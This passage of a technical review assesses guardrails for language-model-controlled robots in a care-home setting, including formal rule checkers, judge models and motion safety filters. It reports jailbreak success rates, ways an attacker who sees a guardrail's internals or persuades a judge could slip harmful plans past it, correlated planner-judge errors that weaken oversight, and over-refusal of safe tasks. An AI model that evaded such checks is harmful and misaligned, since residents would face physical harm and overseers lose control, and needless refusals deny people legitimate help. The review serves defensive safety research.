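This formula forbids the robot from turning the oven off, so it would have blocked a plan to make the kitchen safe that way. RoboGuard approved a plan that left the oven running with its door open, because that plan satisfied the formula. In another case, the model's constraints prohibited switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not removing it from its socket, which also disables it.

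Because the formulas are joined with "and", one that is too weak can't relax the others, so a weak oven rule leaves the tea rule intact. But a formula that is too strict restricts every plan, and if two formulas contradict each other, no plan can satisfy φ_safe. The robot would then have to stop until the model tried again or a person stepped in.

An expert can check a fixed list of formulas, as with the safety chip, but RoboGuard may write new constraints whenever somebody moves a trolley, and a care home won't always have someone on duty who can check them. An affordable substitute would be a set of test plans with known answers. Before using a new φ_safe, the robot could confirm that the formula rejects a plan to hand over scalding tea and accepts the same plan with a wait added. A plan that switches the oven on and leaves it unattended would have exposed the reversed formula above. These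 tests would catch the crudest errors automatically, but they would miss any that nobody thought to test for.

### Does it follow the user's plan as far as possible?

On the project's web page, Ravichandran and colleagues write that RoboGuard produces a plan that "maximally follows user preferences while ensuring safety". Taken literally, this describes an optimisation. Among all plans w′ that satisfy φ_safe, the system would choose the one closest to the user's plan w:

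minimise d(w, w′) subject to w′ ⊨ φ_safe

where d measures the difference between two plans, for instance the number of skill calls somebody would have to add or delete to turn one into the other. For the tea plan with the missing wait, the best answer is easy to find. Adding wait_until_cool(tea) gives a distance of 1, and the resident gets her tea.

The published algorithm is cruder. If the proposed plan is compatible with φ_safe, the algorithm returns the whole plan. Otherwise it abandons the plan and works from φ_safe alone. All three care-home formulas are prohibitions, so a robot can satisfy them all by staying where it is. That outcome is four deletions away from the original plan, and the resident gets nothing. "Maximally" is therefore too strong a word, because the algorithm may ignore the user's preferences completely when the plan is unsafe.

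Feedback can recover some of the lost usefulness. When Wang and colleagues ran RoboGuard, a rejected plan went back to the planner, which could then propose another. A planner that had left out the wait by mistake would probably add it. A planner persuaded by a visitor might keep proposing hot tea, but each new plan would have to pass the same check.

The weakness is clearer when a request mixes harmless and harmful steps. Suppose a visitor says, "Bring the tea, and on the way look in on whoever is in the bathroom." The robot should bring the tea and skip the bathroom. *Safe Task Completion* tests this with 97 long instructions, most of which combine legitimate steps with a harmful one. The undefended planner failed all 97. RoboGuard handled 16 correctly, completing the harmless part or refusing outright if there was none. In nine cases the final plan contained the harm. Most of the rest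 avoided the harm but did not do the job properly.

RuleGraph handled 81 of the same 97 instructions correctly and allowed no harm. It splits an instruction into pieces, discards the harmful ones and plans towards a goal built from the rest. It also completed all 40 harmless instructions in a separate test. The comparison favours RuleGraph somewhat, because its developers wrote the 97 instructions to show the problem it solves. Still, it's fair to expect a household robot to handle such instructions, since a person looking after a parent might well combine several errands in one sentence.

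RuleGraph gives up part of RoboGuard's isolation to do this. Like RoboGuard, it writes its list of possible rules without reading the request, but it then reads the request to choose the relevant ones. It can also drop a rule that would make a step that appears legitimate impossible. A speaker who made a harmful step look legitimate might therefore get the rule against it removed. Later checks are meant to catch this, and no attack succeeded in the published tests, but those checks also use language models.

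### The experiments

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven harmful behaviours, such as harming people and blocking emergency exits. They phrased each behaviour in ten ways and ran the tests in three environments. The planner was GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2024.

Without a guardrail, the planner refused nearly all the direct requests, but when an automated attack reworded them, it carried out up to 92.3%. RoboGuard cut the rate for reworded requests to 2.3% by blocking plans the planner proposed. The planner itself remained just as vulnerable to the attack.

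The team then let the attacker see the guardrail's internals, and the rate rose to 5.2%. *Safe Task Completion* suggests that this helps because an attacker who can read the generated formulas can see which conditions they cover and steer the request towards a hazard they miss. Keeping the formulas secret would make that harder, though a patient attacker could still learn something by seeing which plans the robot refuses.

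The written reasoning also matters. When the root-of-trust model had to write formulas without first reasoning about the scene, failures rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. If each figure comes from one pass through 70 prompts, the increase is from three failures to nine, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An increase is plausible, though, because applying "never harm anyone" to a kettle requires linking several ordinary facts about boiling water.

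The team also tested the guardrail on a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot. The published summary doesn't separate these trials from the simulations. Across both, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from over 92% to below 3%, and the team reports no loss of performance on safe plans. The physical trials test whether the guardrail works with a scene model built from real sensor data, which is harder than working from a simulator's perfect record. But they don't show how the system would perform around cups, kettles and frail people.

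The RuleGraph study repeated the test with the same 70 harmful behaviours but its own attack prompts. RoboGuard let through 5.71% (four of 70), and 10% when the attacker could see its internals. With so few prompts, the difference from the original 2.3% could be chance. When the study replaced GPT-4o throughout the system with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer but lightweight model, the failure rate without access to the internals was 10%. A household that changes the model behind its guardrail should therefore test the guardrail again. RoboGuard did much worse in Wang and colleagues' tests in a household simulator, where 23.85% of jailbreak attempts still ended in the harmful outcome.

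All these tests measure what happens when somebody attacks the planner, not how often the formulas are wrong in ordinary use. Without an attack, a bad formula has no effect until the planner makes a mistake that the formula should have caught.

### Missed meanings

Some of RoboGuard's failures occurred because the root-of-trust model didn't identify what an object could be used for. For example, it didn't treat a hammer as a potential weapon. The scene model represents a hammer only as a node with a name and a location, and most hammers are used for nails. The root-of-trust model has to infer the dangerous use without information about what anyone plans to do with the hammer.

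Because of this isolation, RoboGuard's model has to write constraints that are right for every possible request. A model that could read the request would have a strong hint about whether the hammer was for hanging a picture or hitting somebody. If RoboGuard's model forbids picking up the hammer at all, the robot can't help hang the picture. A formula such as G(holding(hammer) → ¬near(person)) would allow most useful errands but would also stop the robot from handing the hammer to a carpenter.

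Care homes contain many objects like this. A pillow, a plastic bag or a bottle of cleaning fluid is usually harmless but dangerous in a few situations. The language model can infer little from the objects' names about which situation applies, and a scene model that records only names and places leaves out most of the clues. Recording more would help, such as whether a bottle is open or a resident has dementia, provided the robot can measure these details or staff keep them up to date.

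### A person missing from the scene model

Suppose a resident is sitting in the corridor behind a linen trolley, and the robot's camera hasn't detected her. The scene model has no entry for her, so the root-of-trust model writes no constraint about her, and a plan to push the trolley along the corridor passes. Every stage has worked as designed, and the theorem holds. Better reasoning wouldn't help, because nothing in the model's input refers to her.

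A false entry is at least something that a second sensor can contradict or an investigator can find afterwards. A missing entry leaves no such trace. The safest remedy is to write rules so that missing information blocks an action instead of allowing it. For the bathroom, the rule could be

G(¬seen_empty(bathroom) → ¬goto(bathroom))

where seen_empty(bathroom) is true only if a sensor has recently confirmed that the room is empty. If the robot has no information about the room, the robot stays out. It then needs another way to find out, such as a sensor at the door, or the rule will keep it out forever.

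SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, applies the same principle to facts about people. Its language model receives a profile of the person the robot is serving, including a list of relevant facts that the system doesn't have. In the example "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the daughter's age would matter a great deal. The prompt instructs the model to flag such a gap instead of assuming that the person is safe, and a critical gap is one reason SafeGate asks for clarification.

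The model looks for hazards in the command alone, then in the command together with the surroundings, then with the user's profile added. At each level it checks for physical injury, psychological harm such as loss of privacy, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and actions that are safe in themselves but have dangerous consequences. For example, a robot can safely put a tray down on a corridor floor, but someone could trip over it later. Going through this list at each level makes it harder for the model to overlook a whole category.

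SafeGate matches each of these hazards to a template instead of letting the model invent its own constraints. People write the templates in advance, with the conditions that would prevent the harm. If no template fits, the system does not proceed until somebody adds one. A reversed formula like the one for the oven is less likely because a person has written the logic and the model only fills in the objects. However, SafeGate's model does read the user's command, so the wording could sway it. The user also answers SafeGate's questions, and may wrongly say that a resident can manage a hot cup.

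### LabGuard: laboratory rules as runtime checks

Chemistry laboratories have the opposite problem to care homes. They already possess hundreds of detailed safety rules, in manuals and on chemical labels, but the rules are in English. In Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, a language model translates each rule into a form with fixed fields, and a compiler turns the form into a monitor. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, the form looks roughly like this:

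```
type:        chemical_incompatibility
substances:  HCl, NaClO
applies to:  pour, transfer, mix
condition:   destination holds no incompatible substance
severity:    high
response:    block
```

The type selects one of the checking functions that programmers have already written. The "applies to" field lists the skills that trigger the monitor. "Pour" is on the list, so if the robot proposes to pour acid into a flask, the monitor looks up what the flask contains, finds NaClO, and blocks the action. If the translation had left out "transfer", the robot could use that skill to move the same acid into the same flask without a check.

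Once the monitors exist, the language model plays no further part in the decision, so it can't cause delays or be persuaded to allow something unsafe during the task. A care home could treat allergies in much the same way, since a rule against handing peanuts to an allergic resident has the same form as a rule against pouring an acid into bleach.

The fixed form also prevents some rules from compiling. LabGuard rejects or flags a translation that has a missing field, an unknown substance or a condition it can't check. That is better than running a faulty monitor, but it leaves the hazard unguarded until a person deals with the rejection. A laboratory would need to follow up on each flagged rule and perhaps forbid the affected actions in the meantime.

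To train the translator, the team collected 203 rules from laboratory manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, then paraphrased them to make 812 examples. Five annotators reviewed each example. In the hardest general test, the team trained the model on three kinds of source and tested it on the fourth. The model identified the actions a rule applies to with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100, which penalises both missing and extra actions. It reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. This figure understates its accuracy, because the scoring can count "80 < temp" as different from "temp > 80", but conditions were clearly the weak point.

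The team then replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 harmless, against monitors from different sources. For this table, the model had been trained on rules from all four kinds of source.

| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Harmless scenarios wrongly flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 1 |
| Simple text matching | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
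| Correct translations by people | 54 | 4 |

The trained model missed 29 unsafe scenarios. Even a perfect translation would have missed 16 of them, because LabGuard had no type of monitor for the hazards involved, such as reactions that give off heat. The other 13 came from translation errors. More training might fix those, but somebody has to write new checking functions for the 16. Oddly, the first row lists seven catches for a robot without any safety layer, so the monitors may not be responsible for all the catches in the other rows.

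The trained model's monitors also raised false alarms in seven of 30 harmless scenarios, or 23%. In a laboratory, each false alarm might delay work by a few minutes, but staff who see one every fourth or fifth time will be tempted to turn the system off.

Yang and colleagues' main result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. Both figures come from robots with monitors, so they do not compare robots with and without LabGuard. The higher figure is for monitors translated by the base model before any training, and the lower one is for the full system. With simple text matching, the rate was 34.2%, better than with the untrained language model. The safety layer logged these events itself, so the figures might leave out hazards it could not recognise.

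In live simulation, the monitors changed fewer than 0.5% of the robot's control steps, and success rates didn't fall on any task. In a further test, a poorly trained robot poured liquid and a separate program scored the outcome. The full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. One component, a filter that keeps the arm within fixed limits on position and speed, cut violations to 0.9 on its own, without using any of the translated rules.

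## Second models that judge plans and actions

LabGuard's monitors can't stop a hazard for which nobody has written a check, and any guardrail that works from a list has the same gap. A judge model can catch some of these hazards by using what it learned in training. For example, it might stop the robot from delivering the hot-water bottle if the cap is loose, a hazard the hot-drink rule misses.

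A judge can give its verdict on the instruction, the plan or the next action, and ordinary software then enforces it.

### When to ask for a verdict

A judge that reads the instruction works before the robot has moved, so a refusal wastes almost nothing. But it has the least information, because an instruction like "Bring me a cup of tea" doesn't show whether the planner will let the tea cool. It is also directly exposed to a persuasive visitor's words.

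Before the robot moves, a judge can check the order of the steps in the finished plan and detect a missing wait. But the scene may have changed by the time the robot carries out the plan.

A judge that runs just before each action can use a fresh camera image and a record of what the robot has done so far. By then, stopping may be awkward, because the robot could already be beside the resident with a scalding cup. A ten-second check before each of the five skills in a tea errand also adds 50 seconds.

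### EMBGuard: one image and one action

A judge can be a small model trained only for this task. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained two such models in *EMBGuard*, with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each takes a camera image and a text description of a proposed action, and outputs whether the action is risky, one of seven risk types (such as fire or crushing), and a description of the hazard.

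The team made 15,100 pairs of images and actions to teach the model that danger depends on the combination of scene and action. For example, watering a plant that stands above a power strip is risky, but moving the strip is safe, and so is watering the plant when there is no strip. A model that learned only "power strip means danger" would wrongly flag moving the strip.

On 329 real photographs, the larger model judged the risk correctly 54.3% of the time. Always answering "risky" would have scored 54.4%, since 179 of the cases were risky. GPT-5.1 (55.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%) did only slightly better, while people scored 85.6% on a sample of the same test. The model did learn to beat this baseline on computer-generated images like those in its training data, where it scored 71.2%, compared with 63.8% for always answering "risky".

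Choi and colleagues also had judges check simulated household tasks one step at a time. The table shows their results as the two rates that matter most to an operator. The catch rate for EMBGuard is estimated from the other published figures.

| Judge | Risky steps caught | Safe steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.8% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2% | 29.0% |
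| EMBGuard, 4 billion parameters | about 70% | 38.5% |

EMBGuard does about as well as a general model eight times its size and takes only 0.72 seconds per check on one graphics card. But none of these judges is ready for a care home. If EMBGuard wrongly flags 38.5% of safe steps and its errors are independent, a safe five-step task has a 9% chance of finishing without interruption.

The judge's explanation can also mislead the planner. Planners chose the right remedy 90.4% of the time when the team gave them a correct risk type and hazard, but only 28.4% of the time when both were wrong. In the step-by-step test, EMBGuard named the correct hazard for only 23.4% of the steps it flagged, so the planner should probably receive its verdict without the explanation.

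EMBGuard can't detect a lit stove outside the camera's view. It also needs the action described in words, so it can't judge the raw movements of a VLA. The team hasn't tested it on a physical robot.

### MADRA: a debate before planning

Telling a model to think hard about safety can make it refuse too much. In *MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025), a safety prompt made GPT-4o reject 92.9% of unsafe household instructions, but also 23.8% of safe ones. *MADRA* instead uses a debate among three models before the planner starts.

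Each debater receives the instruction and a written description of the surroundings, then gives a verdict with reasons. A fourth model, the critic, scores every argument from 0 to 100 on its logic (v_L), its coverage of the risks (v_R), its evidence (v_E) and its clarity (v_C). The overall score is

S = 0.3 v_L + 0.3 v_R + 0.3 v_E + 0.1 v_C

Suppose a debater argues that boiling water is unsafe because the kettle might have a frayed cord, although nothing in the description mentions one. The critic might give the argument 40 for logic, 60 for risks, 10 for evidence and 90 for clarity, for an overall score of 42. The debaters then read one another's arguments, along with the critic's scores and comments, and can revise their verdicts. The debate ends when they all agree. If they still disagree after the last round, the majority decides.

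With the debate, GPT-4o rejected 96.8% of unsafe instructions and 15.3% of safe ones. GPT-3.5 rejected 90.7% of unsafe instructions with either method, but the debate cut its refusals of safe ones from 33.6% to 7.9%. To test for these wrongful refusals, the team's own benchmark includes harmless instructions that resemble dangerous ones, such as putting a ceramic bowl rather than a metal one in the microwave.

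A debate takes 10 to 15 seconds and costs about five cents with GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues recommend it for occasional high-stakes decisions, not for fast control.

The critic is meant to prevent herd mentality, in which debaters adopt the majority's verdict without good reason. Removing the critic lowered performance by about 5%. However, the debaters agreed at the start on 62% of instructions, and under the published rules that ends the debate before the critic's comments can change anything. If all three debaters miss the same hazard, they will agree at once and the debate will not catch it.

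The critic might also share the debaters' biases. The team replies that checking an argument is easier than producing one, but elsewhere concludes that evaluating takes more ability than generating. Its results don't clearly support either view. With one set of debaters, the system rejected 93.5% of unsafe instructions and 12.2% of safe ones when GPT-3.5 was the critic. With a GPT-4o model as the critic, it rejected 92.0% and 29.5%, which is worse on both counts. With weaker debaters, the GPT-4o critic raised the rejection rate for unsafe instructions from 67.5% to 85.5%. A critic that works well with one set of debaters may work poorly with another, so a care home would have to test the whole combination.

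### PROTEA: the medicine in the box

Throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless somebody's medicine is inside. Suppose the care home gives its robot skills for packing and discarding things, and the planner writes:

```
put_in(medicine, box)
goto(kitchen)
wait_until_cool(tea)
goto(lounge)
throw_away(box)
```

Each step looks harmless by itself. By the last step, the camera may show only a closed box, so EMBGuard could not detect the problem. Altaweel and colleagues demonstrated such a case on a real robot arm, hiding the loss of a medicine container in an ordinary plan for serving coffee.

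PROTEA keeps a record of what has happened to each object. It first removes everything the plan doesn't involve from the scene description. The judge then receives the remaining objects, the earlier actions, the next action and a list of valid actions, and decides whether the next action is malicious. If the action passes, another call to a language model predicts its effects and updates the record, for example to show that a box contains medicine. The judge then has that information when it evaluates throw_away(box).

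The weak point is the prediction. If the language model fails to record that the medicine went into the box, the judge will approve losing the medicine. A camera or a sensor in the gripper could confirm such events on a real robot.

To test PROTEA, the team inserted harmful behaviour into 750 household plans, sometimes with five or more harmless steps between the harmful ones. They compared it with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan once. The results depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4 caught between 51% and 79% of harmful plans in a single reading, and checking step by step raised those rates substantially.

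Stronger judges performed worse with PROTEA. Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of harmful plans in a single reading, and 92.9% of its alarms were correct. With PROTEA, it caught 94.6%, but only 68.9% of its alarms were correct. Grok-3-mini and the two GPT models tested flagged actions such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. The team recommends choosing the method to suit the model. In Popular Science, Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls the system "reasonably accurate", which is a fair description for these tests.

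In a care home, most alarms would probably be false, because harmful plans would be much rarer than in the test. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and flags 5% of harmless ones. If 10 of 1,000 plans are harmful, it will raise about 10 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

### RoboSafe: a judge that writes its own checks

The judge in *RoboSafe* (2025) doesn't give a verdict directly. Before each action, a vision-language model lists the visible objects and their properties, such as whether they are sharp. The system looks up the three most relevant cases in a store of past experience. Guided by these, the model writes conditions that an ordinary program can evaluate. For the hot tea, a simplified condition might be:

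```
block if action is handover
  and object is hot
  and receiver is a resident
```

If any such condition is true, the system blocks the action.

RoboSafe also checks what the robot has done recently. At the start of a task, the model writes timing rules based on the instruction. For example, the robot must take a fork out of the microwave before switching it on, or turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot is about to break such a rule, the system inserts the missing action and resumes the original plan. The rules resemble the LTL rules in Safety Chip, except that no expert verifies them.

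The team tested RoboSafe with three planners, all built on GPT-4o. On average, it cut the share of hazardous instructions that the robot carried out from 84.1% to 4.8%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 96.2% to 89.0%. For longer tasks with timing hazards, which were much harder, the share that ended in a safe plan rose from 10% to 36.7%.

RoboSafe supposedly adds 0.02 seconds to each action, raising the time from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds. A large model can't describe a scene and write conditions that quickly, so the measurement probably leaves that work out.

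A care home should also have a person approve each addition to RoboSafe's store of experience. The store starts with eight examples and grows as the robot works, because the system keeps new conditions if their code runs without an error. But that code can still express a bad rule, such as one that permits handing scalding tea to anybody sitting down, and RoboSafe could then use this rule as a guide when it writes later ones.

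### When the planner and the judge fail together

Suppose the planner wrongly accepts 10% of harmful requests, and the judge wrongly approves 10%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful requests. If they fail on exactly the same requests, both fail on 10% and the judge adds no protection.

Real systems are likely to lie somewhere in between. If p and q are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, then

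P(both fail) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With p = q = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

Researchers have measured ρ for language models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies. The average correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, even though they come from three different companies. These models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a dataset about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

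The table puts some of these correlations into the formula, with both failure rates still at 10%.

| Models compared | Correlation | Both fail | Planner failures that the judge misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models (hypothetical) | 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| A leading model and a smaller open one | 0.07 | 1.6% | 16% |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 4.5% | 45% |
| Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 6.0% | 60% |
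| Models with identical failures (hypothetical) | 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

If the judge's errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the planner's, a judge that catches 90% of all harmful requests catches only 40% of those the planner gets wrong, which are the ones where a second check matters.

These correlations are only a rough guide to robots. Writing a plan and judging it are different tasks, so the planner's and judge's errors might be less alike. But a robot's planner and judge may rely on the same scene model, so one false entry could mislead both. None of the four robot studies measured this correlation. RoboSafe's result is weak evidence about it because the planners in that test accepted nearly everything. A better planner would leave the judge mainly difficult cases, and the judge might fail on many of those too.

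Choosing a judge from another company helps less than expected. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's models were with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even across companies and designs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, so a judge similar to the planner may be too lenient with its plans.

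A weaker judge may therefore give more protection if its errors differ from the planner's. The smaller open models that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong about 34% of the time. If such a judge fails on 34% of harmful requests, and its failures have a correlation of 0.07 with the planner's, both fail on 4.4% of those requests, compared with 6.0% for two leading models. But the weaker judge would probably stop many more harmless errands.

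Adding judges has limited value for the same reason. Kohli calculated that the nine models were worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, and when they were unanimous they were right only 90.9% of the time. MADRA stops debating when there is unanimity, so it may settle on a wrong answer.

### What a judge gains and loses compared with fixed rules

A judge model can cover some hazards that nobody listed and consider things that are hard to put in a formula, such as whether a pile of boxes looks unstable. But the operator can't be sure what the judge will do.

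A formal monitor always gives the same answer for the same plan and scene. Judge models come fairly close when the input is identical. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026), seven judges received the same evidence ten times, and each repeated its verdict 94% to 100% of the time. But a robot rarely meets the same scene twice. Lin and colleagues found that irrelevant changes to a room could reverse a planner's refusal, and such changes would probably also affect a judge built on a similar model.

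An operator also can't prove that a judge will stop every plan of a certain kind, which Ravichandran and colleagues did prove for their checking program. Testing can only show that the failure rate is probably below some level. To be 95% confident that a judge misses fewer than 1% of harmful plans, an operator would need to test it on about 300 varied harmful plans without a miss, and repeat the tests whenever the model changed. The result would apply only to plans like those tested.

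RoboSafe's conditions are readable, so an investigator can find out why the system allowed a handover. Once written, a condition always gives the same answer for the same facts, but the model may write a different condition next time.

The care home could use a judge and a formal monitor together and let either block an action. The judge must not be able to overrule the monitor, or a visitor who persuaded the judge could get around the hot-drink rule. Using both would increase false alarms. If the monitor wrongly stops 2% of harmless errands and the judge 10%, together they could wrongly stop up to 12%. When the judge keeps catching the same hazard, staff could turn it into a fixed rule, which would work the same way every time.

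### Hiding the user's words and limiting the verdict

RoboGuard does not show its second model the user's words. Similarly, the judges in EMBGuard and PROTEA receive actions and scenes without the original request. This makes the judges harder to persuade, but a planner can still pass a visitor's words along. If a skill accepts free text, for example, the planner could write there that a nurse has approved the errand. The judge should therefore receive the plan only as skill names and entries from the scene model.

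MADRA has to read the instruction because the instruction is what it judges. RoboSafe relies only partly on the instruction. Under jailbreak attacks, robots protected by RoboSafe carried out 5.2% of hazardous instructions, about the same as without an attack. The team credits this to reasoning based on the robot's observations and past actions. But RoboSafe also uses the instruction to look up past cases and write its timing rules, so a manipulative request could still influence it.

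Hiding the request from the judge can lead it to block legitimate actions. Suppose a nurse asks the robot to throw away a box of expired pills. Without her request, the judge has no good way to tell this apart from throwing away medicine a resident still needs, and will probably block it. The robot could then ask the nurse to confirm on her tablet, which is safer than letting the judge read a spoken claim that the pills have expired.

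A fixed output format limits the damage a misled judge can do. If the only valid replies are "allow", "block" and "ask a person", the judge can't invent a new action for the robot, and the software can treat any other reply, or no reply, as "block". The format doesn't prevent a wrong "allow", though, and some models can't follow it. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested judges of chatbots' psychological safety. Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable reply for only 22% of items, while Qwen3 14B produced the right format but caught just 2% of the safety failures. A care-home robot with the Llama model as its judge would stop so often that staff would notice the fault within an hour. With the Qwen model, the robot would appear to work normally until somebody tested it with plans known to be harmful.

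## Limits on motion, safety-rated hardware and the law

Even a fast judge model is too slow to prevent a collision. EMBGuard takes 0.72 seconds to check an action, and a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 72 cm in that time, so the motion controller has to enforce the care home's 0.5 m rule.

### How a safety filter limits speed

A safety filter receives each proposed movement before the motors do. It passes a safe command through unchanged and alters an unsafe one as little as possible. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, h(x), where x describes the current state of the robot and its surroundings. Engineers choose the function so that

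h(x) ≥ 0

in every safe state. The filter must then keep h from falling below zero. It can't wait until h reaches zero and brake, because a real robot needs time to stop, so it limits how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer picks. The robot may use up its margin quickly when h is large, but the permitted rate approaches zero as h does. In the worst case, h falls as fast as the rule allows, which gives h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt). This never reaches zero, so a robot that starts safe and always satisfies the condition stays safe.

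Many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the command u closest to the proposed one, u_prop:

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, use this kind of filter on a robot arm. Each correction took their computer about 0.36 milliseconds.

For the care home's rule, let d be the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person, and let h = d − 0.5. With α = 1 per second and a person standing still, a robot approaching at speed v must satisfy

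v ≤ d − 0.5

| Distance to the person | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |

If the controller proposes moving towards the person at 0.4 m/s from 1.5 m away, the filter doesn't change the command. At 0.7 m, it cuts the same command to 0.2 m/s. The limit applies only to movement towards the person, so the robot can still drive away at full speed. A larger α would let the robot approach faster and brake later.

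Now suppose the resident walks towards the robot at 0.3 m/s. Her movement uses up the margin as well, so the condition becomes

v + 0.3 ≤ d − 0.5

At 0.7 m, v can be at most −0.1, so the robot must back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. If there is a wall behind it, no command it can carry out satisfies the condition, and the designer must have decided in advance what the robot does then. Stopping is a good choice here because the home's rule applies only while the robot is driving. The resident may come as close as she likes to a stationary robot.

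The filter also needs a measurement of her speed. If her speed were set to zero, the filter would let the robot continue towards her at up to 0.2 m/s, and the gap between them would fall below the 0.5 m margin in about half a second.

### Filters that use the meaning of a scene

A collision filter allows a robot to carry a cup of water over a laptop, because the robot hits nothing. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a semantic safety filter that turns common-sense hazards like this one into limits on movement.

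The system first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 colour and depth images, and labels each object. GPT-4o then receives the names of the object in the robot's gripper and one object in the scene. It outputs which of 12 spatial relationships, such as "above" or "under", would be unsafe, if any, and whether the robot should take extra care nearby. It also answers a separate question about whether the robot may tilt what it is holding. If the robot is holding a cup of water and the other object is a laptop, the robot must stay out of the space above the laptop, approach it carefully and keep the cup upright. If it is holding a dry sponge, it may move freely above the laptop.

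A conventional program turns the answers into mathematics. For "above", it extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around the resulting column. The barrier function h is negative inside the column and positive outside it, so the filter steers the gripper around the laptop. For "carefully", the program lowers the limit on how fast h may fall. In one demonstration it replaced a limit of h² with h²/4, so the gripper could approach the boundary only a quarter as fast from the same position.

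The program discourages tilting but doesn't forbid it, by adding a penalty for rotation to the quantity the filter minimises. The team chose this so that the filter would be less likely to run out of permitted commands. The compromise matters in a care home, because a tilted cup of hot tea can scald somebody even if the cup stays within its permitted space.

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm that people steered by remote control. The table gives the average share of time the arm violated at least one constraint, for five of the eight combinations they tried.

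| Object held and surroundings | No filter | Filter for collisions and other geometric limits | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The team measured violations against constraints that GPT-4o had produced, so the zeros, like Safety Chip's perfect score, show that the filter enforces its constraints but not that those constraints are right.

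A separate test compared GPT-4o's answers with more than 50 known constraints. Asked to list them all at once, the model found 78%, but only 29% of the constraints it proposed were correct. Asking about one pair of objects at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. The team adjusted the prompt until it did well on their validation data, so results in an unfamiliar home might be worse. Even at 60%, two in five proposed constraints are unnecessary, and a robot that follows them may take strange detours. In a small user study, though, the filter didn't slow people down. They completed 132 bottle deliveries an hour with it and 120 without.

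In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped robots running learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. But nothing in the test scenes moved unless the robot moved it. If a resident sat down under the arm's path after the robot had made its map, the filter would have no column above her lap.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

A VLA produces no plan to check, so safety depends more on a filter on its movements. AEGIS, built by Hu and colleagues, was an early attempt at such a filter. From the instruction and an image of the scene, a vision-language model identifies the one object the arm is most likely to hit. A detector locates the object, and a program encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand, and the barrier function measures the gap between the two.

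In 1,600 simulated episodes, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task completion also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked something over and then couldn't reach its target.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. Nearly a third of the filtered episodes still had a collision. They attribute these collisions to mistakes in identifying or locating the obstacle, and to a clean-up step that can make it appear smaller than it is. The filter also didn't protect the rest of the arm, so the elbow could still hit the obstacle.

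*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the protection to the wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. A camera also tracks the obstacle's position, updating it every quarter of a second. The table shows averages over six conditions, five with a moving obstacle. Every row uses the same VLA, π0.5.

| System | Collisions | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
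|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS, from Hu and colleagues | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Filter from Agarwal | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

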